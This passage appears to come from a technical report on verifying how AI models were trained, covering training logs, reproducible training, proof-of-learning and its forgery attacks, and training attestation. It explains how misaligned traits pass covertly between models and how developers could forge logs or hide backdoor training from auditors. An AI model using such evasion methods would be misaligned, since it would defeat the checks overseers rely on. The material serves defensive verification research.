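Text written by a model can also draw on earlier documents. K2 Horizon's pretraining data included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. To make one collection of 3.18 trillion tokens, the team started with questions from Quora and another public dataset and had a language model write five follow-up questions for each. It then retrieved eight documents per question from its web corpus and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write a text based on them. A manifest entry reading "written by GPT-OSS-120B" would be true but would omit the eight documents, one of which might be a paper from the pathogen archive. Sample records from the published collection contain only the text and a token count, which is not enough to trace a text to its sources.

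Another 1.5 trillion tokens are mathematical solutions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote and GPT-OSS rewrote as dialogues. Each text's record should name both models, but an outsider can't trace the text much further back, because neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has published its model's training data.

Knowing which model wrote a text can help developers clean their training data. The K2 team removed the outputs of certain Qwen and Llama models from other organisations' instruction data, which required knowing which texts those models had written. The team could also remove a habit of GPT-OSS, which ended 73% of its programming tasks with "Good luck!".

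Some traits can pass from one model to another through training data that shows no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the permitted format. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable increase.

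Harmful traits passed between models in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had this model generate numbers, removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers, some of which endorsed violence, to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. The original GPT-4.1 gave none, and students trained on numbers from normal models gave them less than 1% of the time. Language models asked to find the trait in the data could not detect it reliably.

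The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If the two start from the same weights and the teacher has taken one small training step, a sufficiently small step of training on the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher's objective, whatever the inputs. The proof covers only a single step, while the experiments used thousands.

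The K2 models are probably at little risk from this, since the team reports training them from fresh weights. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of its model to write training data for another version with the same starting weights. The developer could correctly list that data in a manifest as plain numbers, and a search for text from the pathogen archive would find nothing, yet the data could still pass on a trait that the first version had picked up from the archive. To support a claim that the archive had no influence on the model, the developer would have to record the exact checkpoint that produced each model-written text and account for that checkpoint's training too.

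## Logging a training run so that it can be repeated

A manifest lists the data that a developer collected. A verifier who wants to repeat part of the training also needs the training log, which records what the developer did with that data. One of the most complete logs so far is for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters (weights) that the company Gensyn pretrained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* how they trained it so that anyone can re-run any step of pretraining and get exactly the same weights.

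### What the log contains

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, or the seed and code that produce them | The replay has to begin from the same numbers |
| Optimizer state | Most training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, which affect the next one |
| Random seeds and the random number generator | They determine the shuffling of the data and any other random choices |
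| Data order | The replay has to use the same batch at each step |
| Code, settings and library versions | A new version of a library may carry out the same calculation differently |
| Hardware layout | The type and number of chips, and the division of work among them, affect rounding |
| Interruptions | Restarts, skipped steps and manual changes all affect the final weights |

The seed alone is not enough to repeat a run, because different chips can produce different random numbers from the same seed. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that one PyTorch function gave the same results on five types of chip for lists of up to 40,960 random numbers. At 40,961, the results from one older chip no longer matched the rest. The OPEN-1B team avoided the problem by computing each random number directly from the seed and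 the number's position in the list.

The team derived the order of its data from the seed (42) and the manifests, so it did not have to store the order. The order does not depend on the number of chips. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from a saved checkpoint. The team confirmed the restarts by comparing hashes for the steps it had run twice. It skipped 10 of the 80,957 updates after two batches produced unusually large ones, so a replay must skip the same ten to end with the same weights.

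### What the log costs to store

A full checkpoint often takes 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight the model computes with, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 4 for each of two running averages. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one checkpoint takes 1.4 terabytes and a thousand take 1.4 petabytes. OPEN-1B has no second copy of the weights, so it needs 10 bytes per parameter, or 16 gigabytes per checkpoint. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, for a total of about 13 terabytes.

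Saving checkpoints less often makes the log smaller but lengthens each replay. In a test on a Qwen3 language model, *OVIG* reports that keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996. But the verifier then has to re-run 2,000 steps to check any part of the run, and small errors can build up over those steps.

Hashes help an auditor check the steps between checkpoints. The OPEN-1B team hashed the batch, weights and optimizer state at every step. An auditor can therefore start from the checkpoint at step 100, re-run 50 steps and compare the result with the hash for step 150. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, a fifth of the running time on the six machines the team used. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this delay by computing the hashes on the training chips.

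### Why honest repeats differ

Two honest runs with the same log can still produce different weights. Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after nearly every operation. The order of a sum can therefore change its result, as an example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

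0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer rounds 10²⁰ + 0.1 back to 10²⁰, so the 0.1 is lost. In training, the differences caused by the order of addition are usually tiny. Srivastava and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 as 32-bit numbers and got about 0.200000003 in one order and 0.200000018 in another.

A GPU, the type of chip used for most training, splits a long sum among many units working in parallel. How it splits the sum depends on the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the batch size and the kernel (the small program that carries out the operation). Some kernels add partial results in whatever order the units finish, so the order can change even between runs on the same machine. Chips also differ in how they round. When calculating a × b + c, one chip may round once and another twice. By default, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's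 keep them.

Software settings don't always make a run repeatable. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a language model run twice on the same NVIDIA system gave exactly the same numbers at only 30% of positions in the text. PyTorch's deterministic mode, which is meant to select repeatable kernels, made no difference. The cause was one attention kernel, and switching it off made the runs identical.

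Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting it on different hardware too. An outside verifier will often need reproducibility, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch guarantees determinism only for one release on one platform.

The resulting reproduction error grows as training continues. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of GPU, with the same data order and seed, and got accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. The average distance between the weights was 1.1, compared with 133 between runs with different data orders. But even the smallest error produces a completely different hash. The verifier can set a threshold for acceptable differences, or the developer can try to eliminate them.

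### Rounding logs and the search for a disputed step

Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the differences in training results between GPUs by having the developer log some of its rounding decisions. In their scenario, a client pays a developer to train a model, becomes suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat the run. They call the approach optimistic because the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it.

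The company computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer of the network to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when the company's and the auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if they were rounding to whole numbers and the company got 2.499 while the auditor got 2.501, the company would round to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this, the company logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and also uses 2.

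The company records whether it rounded up or down only when its result is close to the halfway point, and otherwise writes "ignore". Copying every decision could give the auditor a different result. If the company gets 3.001 and the auditor gets 2.999, both round to 3, but an auditor told to round down, as the company did, would get 2.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on every pair of the three GPU types. They tested it on the full training of ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million parameters) and on fine-tuning GPT-2 (a language model with 117 million parameters) on Shakespeare. When they rounded without the log, the runs still diverged.

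The company and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and build a Merkle tree over the hashes. If the two roots match, the audit ends. If they differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where they disagree.

1. The two sides compare the hashes for the first half of the run.
2. If these differ, the first disagreement is in that half. If they match, it is in the second half.
3. They split that half in two and repeat until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, where the first matches and the second does not.

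If the company and an auditor disagree about a run with 1,000 checkpoints, a binary search over the checkpoint hashes takes about ten rounds to narrow the dispute to two consecutive checkpoints. A judge can then settle it by re-running only the training between them. The search also protects the company, because an auditor can't simply assert that the training was wrong. A company that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

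The company's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as training without rounding or logging, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Keeping the log small was much harder, even though Srivastava and colleagues packed five decisions into each byte. After compression, the log took up 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, about as much as storing the weights. For GPT-2 it took up 20 megabytes, compared with the 2.78 gigabytes they calculated for storing the weights at every step.

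GPT-2's log was small partly because each batch had only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a batch of 4.7 million tokens, the size used for most of OPEN-1B's training, would add about 180 gigabytes to the log at every step. Nearly all of that would be unnecessary, since the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, out of many millions of logged decisions. But nobody can yet predict which decisions will need correcting.

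The auditor also has to repeat the whole run to build its own tree, which few outsiders could afford for a large model. Srivastava and colleagues did not cover training spread over many machines. They also point out that a dishonest company could manipulate the log. If the auditor's results are close to a boundary in n places, the company can choose among 2ⁿ sets of decisions and keep the model it likes best. They think the company could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because n is small and the data and settings stay fixed, but they leave the question open.

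### Deterministic training in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an explanation of why language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the most probable token. The company traced most of the variation to batch size (Willison, 2025). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Many kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model.

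Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs with these kernels. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from earlier work in which generating text took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long.

Training is also hard to repeat exactly because the kernels that calculate weight updates often add numbers in the order in which the GPU's units finish, which can vary between runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how the company removed this variation. In the attention calculation, for example, each GPU unit now stores its partial sums in its own space, and a later step adds them in a fixed order. DeepSeek aimed for results that match exactly across pretraining, post-training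 and normal use, and says the kernels add minimal overhead.

DeepSeek's work is important evidence that deterministic training is practical for a leading developer. DeepSeek said it wanted determinism for debugging, studying training stability and keeping post-training consistent. An outsider would still need its data, code and log to repeat a step. DeepSeek also randomly rounds up or down some of the updates its GPUs exchange, so an exact replay would have to use the same random numbers.

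Other developers may also be training deterministically, since *DASH* (2026) describes the practice as increasingly standard in industry. The slowdown depends on the method. *DASH* found that deterministic attention kernels could reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and recovered part of the loss by scheduling the work better. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, but its training runs are repeatable only if the hardware and its layout stay the same.

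The OPEN-1B team wanted auditors to be able to use ordinary computers, including Apple laptops, so it fixed the order of every sum and imposed the same rounding rules on all hardware. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. The run took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, which would be more than three and a half years of work for a single GPU, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each check a few steps. Those auditors must rely on Gensyn's proprietary library for the calculations. The evidence covers only pretraining.

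Rhyner and colleagues found a more efficient way to get identical results on different hardware, by avoiding rounding within sums. They train with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a GPU can often add their products exactly, and an exact sum is the same in any order. Their system uses slower exact arithmetic wherever it can't confirm that the GPU's result is exact. In a 200-step test on Qwen3-8B, the weights and optimizer state were identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

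| Method | What can change without changing the result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing | 2% more time |
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Batch size | 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, for generating text |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPU type, among three from NVIDIA | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer, plus the rounding log |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Number of GPUs, division of work, AMD or NVIDIA | 12% to 61% more time with larger inputs |
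| Donaghy and colleagues | Number of chips, and a choice of NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs or ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

### Repeating reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which shapes much of a model's safety behaviour, is harder to repeat than pretraining because the model generates its own training data. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the output may then be completely different. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* compared two ways of running a model that would give the same results in exact arithmetic. They produced the same text in only 20 of 32 cases.

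Training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group, so if one attempt changes, the training signal from every attempt in the group changes too. In the earlier example of 4 successes in 16 attempts, if one failure becomes a success in the replay, the original successes go from 0.8 above the average of the others to 0.73 above it, and the remaining failures go from 0.27 below to 0.33 below.

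Many developers also use one program to generate a model's attempts and another to compute the updates. The two may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, so a model that is supposed to learn from its own attempts in effect learns from those of a slightly different model. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects, including Thinking Machines Lab's, that have made the two programs give identical results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes changes to SGLang, a program for running language models, that build on Thinking Machines Lab's work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that an extension of this work, made with another project, slime, allows fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

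Even if the programs match, a rerun can differ from the original when training depends on outside systems. A model learning to use tools may search a website that later changes, or run out of time because a server is slow. The grader may be another company's model that is no longer available. The developer therefore has to log every tool response, timeout and score.

To save time, some machines may generate attempts while others update the weights. A long attempt may then begin with the weights from step 500 and end with those from step 503, and slow attempts may go into a later batch. The log has to show which weights were used to generate each part of an attempt and which attempts went into each update.

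A developer can avoid regenerating the attempts by logging their text and treating it as ordinary training data. For 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, the log takes about 164 megabytes per step, far less than a checkpoint. A verifier could then re-run the grader, if it is still available, and recompute the update. But this would not show that the model wrote the attempts. A developer could write examples of a backdoor itself and log them as the model's. To rule that out, the verifier has to regenerate the attempts from the logged weights and seeds, using software that reproduces them exactly.

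## Checking a log by re-running samples of it

Few verifiers could afford to repeat a large model's whole training run. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check called proof-of-learning, in which the verifier re-runs only some of the logged steps. They designed it so that a company whose model had been stolen could use its log to show that it had done the training, and so that a company that paid others to train a model could check that they had done the work.

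### How proof-of-learning works

The developer logs the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the optimizer and the loss. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief therefore can't copy the log and claim to have published it first.

Two neighbouring checkpoints mark off a segment of k training steps. The verifier then works as follows.

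1. It checks the starting weights, either with the statistical test for random weights or, if they came from an earlier model, by verifying that model's own log.
2. It chooses the segments to re-run.
3. For each of these, it loads the checkpoint at the start, obtains the listed examples and compares them with their hashes.
4. It runs the k logged steps and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, W′.
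5. It accepts the segment if d(W, W′) ≤ δ, where W is the logged checkpoint, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the acceptance threshold.

The log passes if the starting weights and every segment the verifier re-ran pass. When a model descends from a series of earlier models, each of them needs a log, and the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest developer grows with each log. If a verifier has a 99% chance of accepting each honest log, it has only about a 90% chance of accepting a chain of ten.

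### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to be above the reproduction error, or honest developers will fail the check. It also has to be well below the reference distance, which is the distance between two models that started from different random weights and received the same data in different batches. Models that far apart are no more similar than if unrelated developers had trained them.

Jia and colleagues measured both distances on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories instead of ten. Each run made 200 passes through 50,000 images at 390 steps per pass, for a total of 78,000 steps.

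For ResNet-20, re-running a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the reference distance, but re-running the whole training gave 96%, even with the same starting weights, data and data order. The repeated model ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated one would have. The verifier therefore has to return to a logged checkpoint before each replay, so that errors cannot build up. PyTorch's deterministic settings cut the error for the whole run to 57% of the reference distance, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help with ResNet-50.

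The error stayed well below the reference distance when the team saved a checkpoint only once per pass, as many developers do anyway. But each pass is then a single segment, so the verifier has to repeat the whole pass to check it. If a pass has S steps and the verifier checks Q segments of k steps each, it re-runs Qk/S of the training. For example, checking five segments of 10 steps in a 390-step pass means re-running 50 steps, or 13%.

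The verifier may also see much more of the data than this share suggests. If it re-runs 5 of the 390 steps in every pass, it repeats only 1.3% of the training, but over 200 passes it can expect to receive 92% of the images. This is a smaller risk for developers of language models, because they usually show the model most documents only once or twice.

### Checking the largest updates first

In each pass, Jia and colleagues checked the segments in which the weights had moved furthest, rather than a random sample, because genuine updates tend to be small, while a forger's shortcuts tend to leave large jumps.

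Checking the largest update in each pass was tested on a spliced log. A thief makes such a log by training a new model briefly from random weights, training a stolen model a little further, and joining the two genuine logs as the beginning and end of a single run. Every step is valid except the one across the join, where the weights jump by about the reference distance. The verifier finds the join after re-running at most 200 steps. If it re-ran 200 steps chosen at random, its chance of finding the join would be 1 in 390.

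A thief could also try to reconstruct a training run by working backwards from the final weights. Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much computation as training, because each backward step requires at least one calculation of the kind used in a forward step. They could not prove this in general and presented it as a conjecture.

### What random sampling can catch

A verifier that chooses segments at random can calculate its chance of catching a forger. Suppose that a share f of the segments is false and that a false segment always fails when the verifier re-runs it. One randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, so m of them are all honest with probability (1 − f)^m. The verifier therefore finds at least one false segment with probability

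1 − (1 − f)^m

If 100 of a log's 10,000 segments are false, f is 0.01, and the probability that 300 replays include at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one segment is false, f is 0.0001 and the probability drops to about 3%. The table gives the figures for a verifier that never picks the same segment twice.

| False segments among 10,000 | Chance of finding one with 300 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
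|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |

Replaying a random sample of a log's segments can catch large-scale fraud with little computation. If 1% of the segments are false, about 300 replays give a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the log has 10,000 segments or ten million. *Training Witnesses*, by contrast, proposes a scheme in which the computation needed for checking grows in proportion to the length of the training, though it is meant to stay well below that of a full re-run.

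Re-running a sample of segments is likely to miss small additions to the training. A developer could train honestly for 9,999 of 10,000 segments and secretly add training on examples of a backdoor in the other one. If it logs only the permitted batches, only that segment will fail the check, and the verifier has to re-run nearly the whole log to be reasonably sure of finding it. A single segment can also contain a lot of training, about 470 million tokens in most of the OPEN-1B run.

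Sampling evenly across the run would also place few samples in the short stages at the end, where developers do most of their safety training. A verifier interested in a safety objective would do better to sample those stages separately or re-run them in full. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, re-running everything after pretraining would take roughly a sixth of the original time on the same cluster.

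The formula assumes that the developer doesn't know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the segments are chosen using a random number generated only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. Its measured detection rates on small networks roughly matched the formula.

### How forged logs passed

The formula also assumes that false segments fail when the verifier re-runs them. Within months of the original paper, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) challenged that assumption. The thief in their attack has the final weights and training images but no log. Instead of training, the thief invents a series of checkpoints and alters the images slightly until a replay would fall within the threshold. In most of their tests, the forged logs had smaller errors than genuine ones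 and took less work to produce.

All seven inventors of proof-of-learning then helped write a reply, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They accepted that the method was insecure but thought that Zhang and colleagues had missed the main reasons. One of the earlier attacks was meant to move a model all the way to the stolen weights with a single batch of altered images, but neither team could make it work. An image in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 changes about 270,000 weights, so altering images gives the forger too little control over the update.

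Another of the attacks did work, but only with lenient settings. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used segments of 100 steps and a threshold of 10% of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack failed. The verifier should choose these settings, so it could have blocked this attack by requiring shorter segments.

Fang and colleagues found two weaknesses that this would not fix. The more serious one comes from using the same threshold for every segment. The check compares the logged checkpoint with the recomputed one, but it does not test whether the logged training explains the change in weights. Suppose the threshold is 0.8% of the reference distance. In one segment, the logged weights move by 0.1% of that distance, while in the replay they move by 0.1% in the opposite direction. The two results are only 0.2% apart, so the segment passes. A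 log made up of such small movements can lead from random weights to a stolen model without any real training.

Forging a log in this way takes very little computation. Fang and colleagues measured it in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on an input. They estimated that an honest training step takes the equivalent of about three, so a segment of 100 steps takes about 300. The forger needs at most one per segment. As a result, the attack took less than a fortieth of the computation that Zhang and colleagues' attack did, and on CIFAR-100 the errors in its forged logs were less than a tenth as large. These logs passed at a threshold of 0.8% even when the verifier re-ran every segment, so more sampling would not have helped.

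The other weakness is that the verifier checks only the largest updates. A forger who knows that the verifier will check five updates per pass can compute five large ones honestly and make up the rest. In the experiments, the verifier picked the honestly computed ones every time. Jia and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2021 and suggested checking some random segments too.

These results are a bigger problem for a regulator than for the owner of a stolen model. An owner is fairly safe if forging a log costs more than training the model, because a thief then gains nothing by forging one. A developer that wants to hide what it trained on has already paid for the training, and it might spend as much again on a convincing log. Under the fixed threshold, it would not need to spend that much, because the small-movement attack works with any data. The developer could list only licensed text and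 still pass, so the original check gives almost no support to a claim about training data.

### Repairs

Fang and colleagues propose a threshold that shrinks with the update. If g is the logged change in the weights over a segment and g′ is the change in the replay, the verifier accepts the segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The gap between the two changes must be smaller than either of them, which also means that the angle between their directions is less than 60 degrees. In the earlier example, the gap was twice as long as each change, so the segment would now fail. The new rule rejected the forged logs from both teams. It also accepted five honest runs with a learning rate, which scales every update, 100 times smaller than usual. Honest developers who train in small steps should therefore still pass, although Fang and colleagues do not claim that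 the rule is the best possible.

They also want the developer to commit to all its data when it submits the log. Otherwise, a forger could wait to hear which segments the verifier has chosen and invent data only for those. The developer can keep the data private until the check and then send the verifier what it needs. A 2022 cleverhans blog post replying to Zhang and colleagues, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, warns that publishing the data can help forgers as well as harm privacy.

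Timestamps settle a dispute between a model's owner and a thief, because the owner's log will be older. They are less useful against a developer that misreports how it trained its own model, because nobody else has an earlier log to compare with the developer's.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines random replays with rules that the whole log must satisfy. For instance, the order of the data should be verifiably random, most updates should not closely resemble one another, and the performance of the checkpoints should improve in line with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of training. A forger would then have to invent checkpoints that both pass the replays and look like a plausible training history.

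If training were exactly repeatable, an honest replay would always give the same weights, so the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and reject even a tiny deviation. In 2021, Jia and colleagues hoped that better random number generators might remove most of the noise. The OPEN-1B team has since achieved exact replay for pretraining, but with a large loss of speed. Exact replay also doesn't make the verifier more likely to sample a false segment. If it replays 300 of 10,000 segments, it still has a 97% chance of missing a single false one.

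### Why a proof of security needs a better theory of training

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove that proof-of-learning is secure, because doing so would require answering open questions about optimization, the process by which training finds good weights.

Under mild assumptions, each step provably has a smallest threshold that accepts a required share of honest replays, such as 99%. To calculate it, the verifier would need to know how errors from hardware and software vary at that step, which depends on the machine, the program and the current weights. There is also a largest threshold that keeps accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If it is lower than the threshold honest developers need, no threshold can meet both requirements.

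Re-running part of a log gives the same assurance as re-running all of it only if the part is what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset, chosen so that if any update in the log is false, at least one in the subset is false too. To find one, the verifier would need to know which updates the model needed to reach its final weights, or which could not have happened unless the earlier ones were correct. Researchers who study optimizers have not solved this problem. The verifier can sample updates at random without this knowledge, but then has only some probability of detecting a false update.

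Finally, a forged log might contain no false segments. Someone who knows the final weights might find a second, genuine training path to them that takes less computing than the original. Every segment would then pass, even with a threshold of zero. For simple models that have a single best set of weights, any full training run reaches it. Training a deep network can produce many different sets of weights, and nobody knows whether a valid path to one of them takes less computing to find if you already have those weights.

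Fang and colleagues looked for such a path without success. Separately trained copies of ResNet-20 ended up about 71 apart, farther than the 55 between a typical copy and a model with all its weights at zero. Starting from new random weights, the team calculated the update that each training image would produce on its own, and none of these updates brought the model closer to the target. When they let the forger use an update rule designed to aim at the target, the distance shrank, but it was still well above zero after as much computing as honest training would need. They believe no workable method exists at present, but expect any future one to come from progress in learning theory.

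A dishonest developer has an easier task than this thief, because it already has a genuine path and can use the forging attack of Thudi and colleagues to disguise the data behind it. Fang and colleagues propose a commitment made along with the finished log, which is too late to prevent that.

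## Checking that nothing was left out of the log

Re-running a random sample of the segments in a log is likely to miss a small amount of training that the developer left out. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that take little enough computation to run on every segment, or even every step.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a set of such checks, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier its data, settings and checkpoints. Unlike proof-of-learning, the method is also meant to stop forgers willing to spend more than the training cost.

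They start by tying the random seed to the data. The developer computes

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where d₁ to dₙ are the documents, H is a hash function, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public formulas turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps one document in its log, the seed changes, and the new starting weights and data order no longer match the checkpoints. The verifier can recompute the seed after the run, so it doesn't have to supply a random number beforehand. Choi and colleagues think that finding a second dataset that leads to the same weights would take an infeasible number of attempts, but they support this only with an informal argument.

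The other checks use the fact that a model fits a passage best shortly after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with a memorization score:

score = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

If the model's loss is 3.2 on text it has never seen and 3.0 on a passage, the passage scores 0.2, the difference between the two. In experiments, data from a training segment usually had its highest average score at the next checkpoint, and the score then faded.

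1. It recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the data order against it.
2. For every segment, it takes a small sample of the logged passages, such as 1%, and measures how much their scores rose between the checkpoints before and after.
3. It counts how many of them rose by more than the median for the training data as a whole. If the log lists the wrong data, about half should do so by chance. The odds of 70 or more out of 100 doing so by chance are about 1 in 25,000.
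4. It checks that the loss on held-out text changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
5. It re-runs the segments that look suspicious, along with a few random ones.

With a 1% sample, the tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original training, not counting the re-runs.

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of fraud on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

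| Attack | What the forger did | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joined the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data after the join |
| Interpolation | Invented checkpoints by blending two real ones | No sign that the model had just trained on the logged data |
| Subtraction | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Too many logged passages whose scores hardly rose |
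| Addition | Added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | Weights that moved unusually far |

The subtraction test could expose a developer that claims to have used safety data but skipped it, because it gives the verifier an upper limit on the share of logged data that went unused. Suppose the scores of 10% of held-out passages rose by less than a certain amount. The scores of unused passages should change in a similar way, so about 10% of those passages should also fall below that amount. If only 4% of all logged passages do, at most about 40% of the logged passages went unused.

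Undeclared additions are much harder to find. The verifier can't test the model's memory of text the verifier doesn't know about, so it has to rely on how far the weights moved. The smallest addition in the experiments was roughly 25 million tokens of code, or 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens. A few hundred documents that plant a backdoor would move the weights far less. A developer might also lower the learning rate for a while to disguise a larger addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

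Later work supports this assessment. *OVIG* reports an attack that pushed a language model towards wrong answers on 100 chosen examples, as hard as the verifier's test allowed. The attack succeeded on 86 examples when the verifier used a memorization test, the same number as with no test. The experiment used a simplified version of the method that left out the re-runs.

The memorization effect became clearer as models grew from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, which is encouraging for even larger models. But in the smallest model, the effect weakened towards the end of training.

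### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that records every update during training. The attestor, a protected program on the developer's machine, writes and signs the record. At each step, it does the following:

1. Before the update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records new fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state.
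3. It computes a random number from the record so far, using secret material that the developer can't see. In the main tests, this number called for a replay in 1% of steps.
4. If it calls for a replay, the machine repeats the declared step at once and the attestor compares the results.
5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, and links the entry to the previous one.

The verifier later checks that the state at the end of each step matches the state at the start of the next. Secret training between two steps would cause a mismatch. A developer could still slip extra text into a step, but would have to do so before knowing whether the attestor would replay that step. The attestor also records the compiled training code and its size, because a developer could otherwise hide data inside the code.

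Replaying a step immediately on the same machine avoids the rounding differences between types of chip and means the developer doesn't have to store a full checkpoint for every step. But the training has to be deterministic.

To fingerprint the weights quickly, the attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower random matrix, a step called projection, and hashes the result. Suppose projection reduces a row of two weights, w₁ and w₂, to the single number 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Changing only one weight always changes that number, but a forger who changes both can keep it the same, for instance by adding 0.4 to w₁ and subtracting 0.3 from w₂. In general, if projection reduces each row to l numbers, a change to a row must alter at least l + 1 of its weights to go undetected.

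During each replay, the attestor also compares one randomly chosen weight. This check is more likely to expose a change that affects many weights, but the proven guarantee is weak for changes that the projection misses. If 1% of steps are replayed, the proven chance of detection is 1% multiplied by the share of weights that changed, so a change to half the weights has only a 0.5% chance of being detected. In practice, such changes were hard to exploit. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's output on chosen text without changing the projection, but the projection exposed every attempt they report.

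They also tested the whole system by adding, removing and swapping training text. When it replayed 1% of steps, the system detected nearly every attack that used as much text as earlier research had found necessary to poison a model. It caught additions that Choi and colleagues' method missed.

But Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared text evenly over the run, so the attestor had many chances to catch it. A developer that put all of it into one step would escape 99 times out of 100, because a single random draw would decide whether the attestor replayed that step. More frequent replays would catch the developer more often but take more compute. The verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure, to stop a developer from starting again whenever the attestor catches it.

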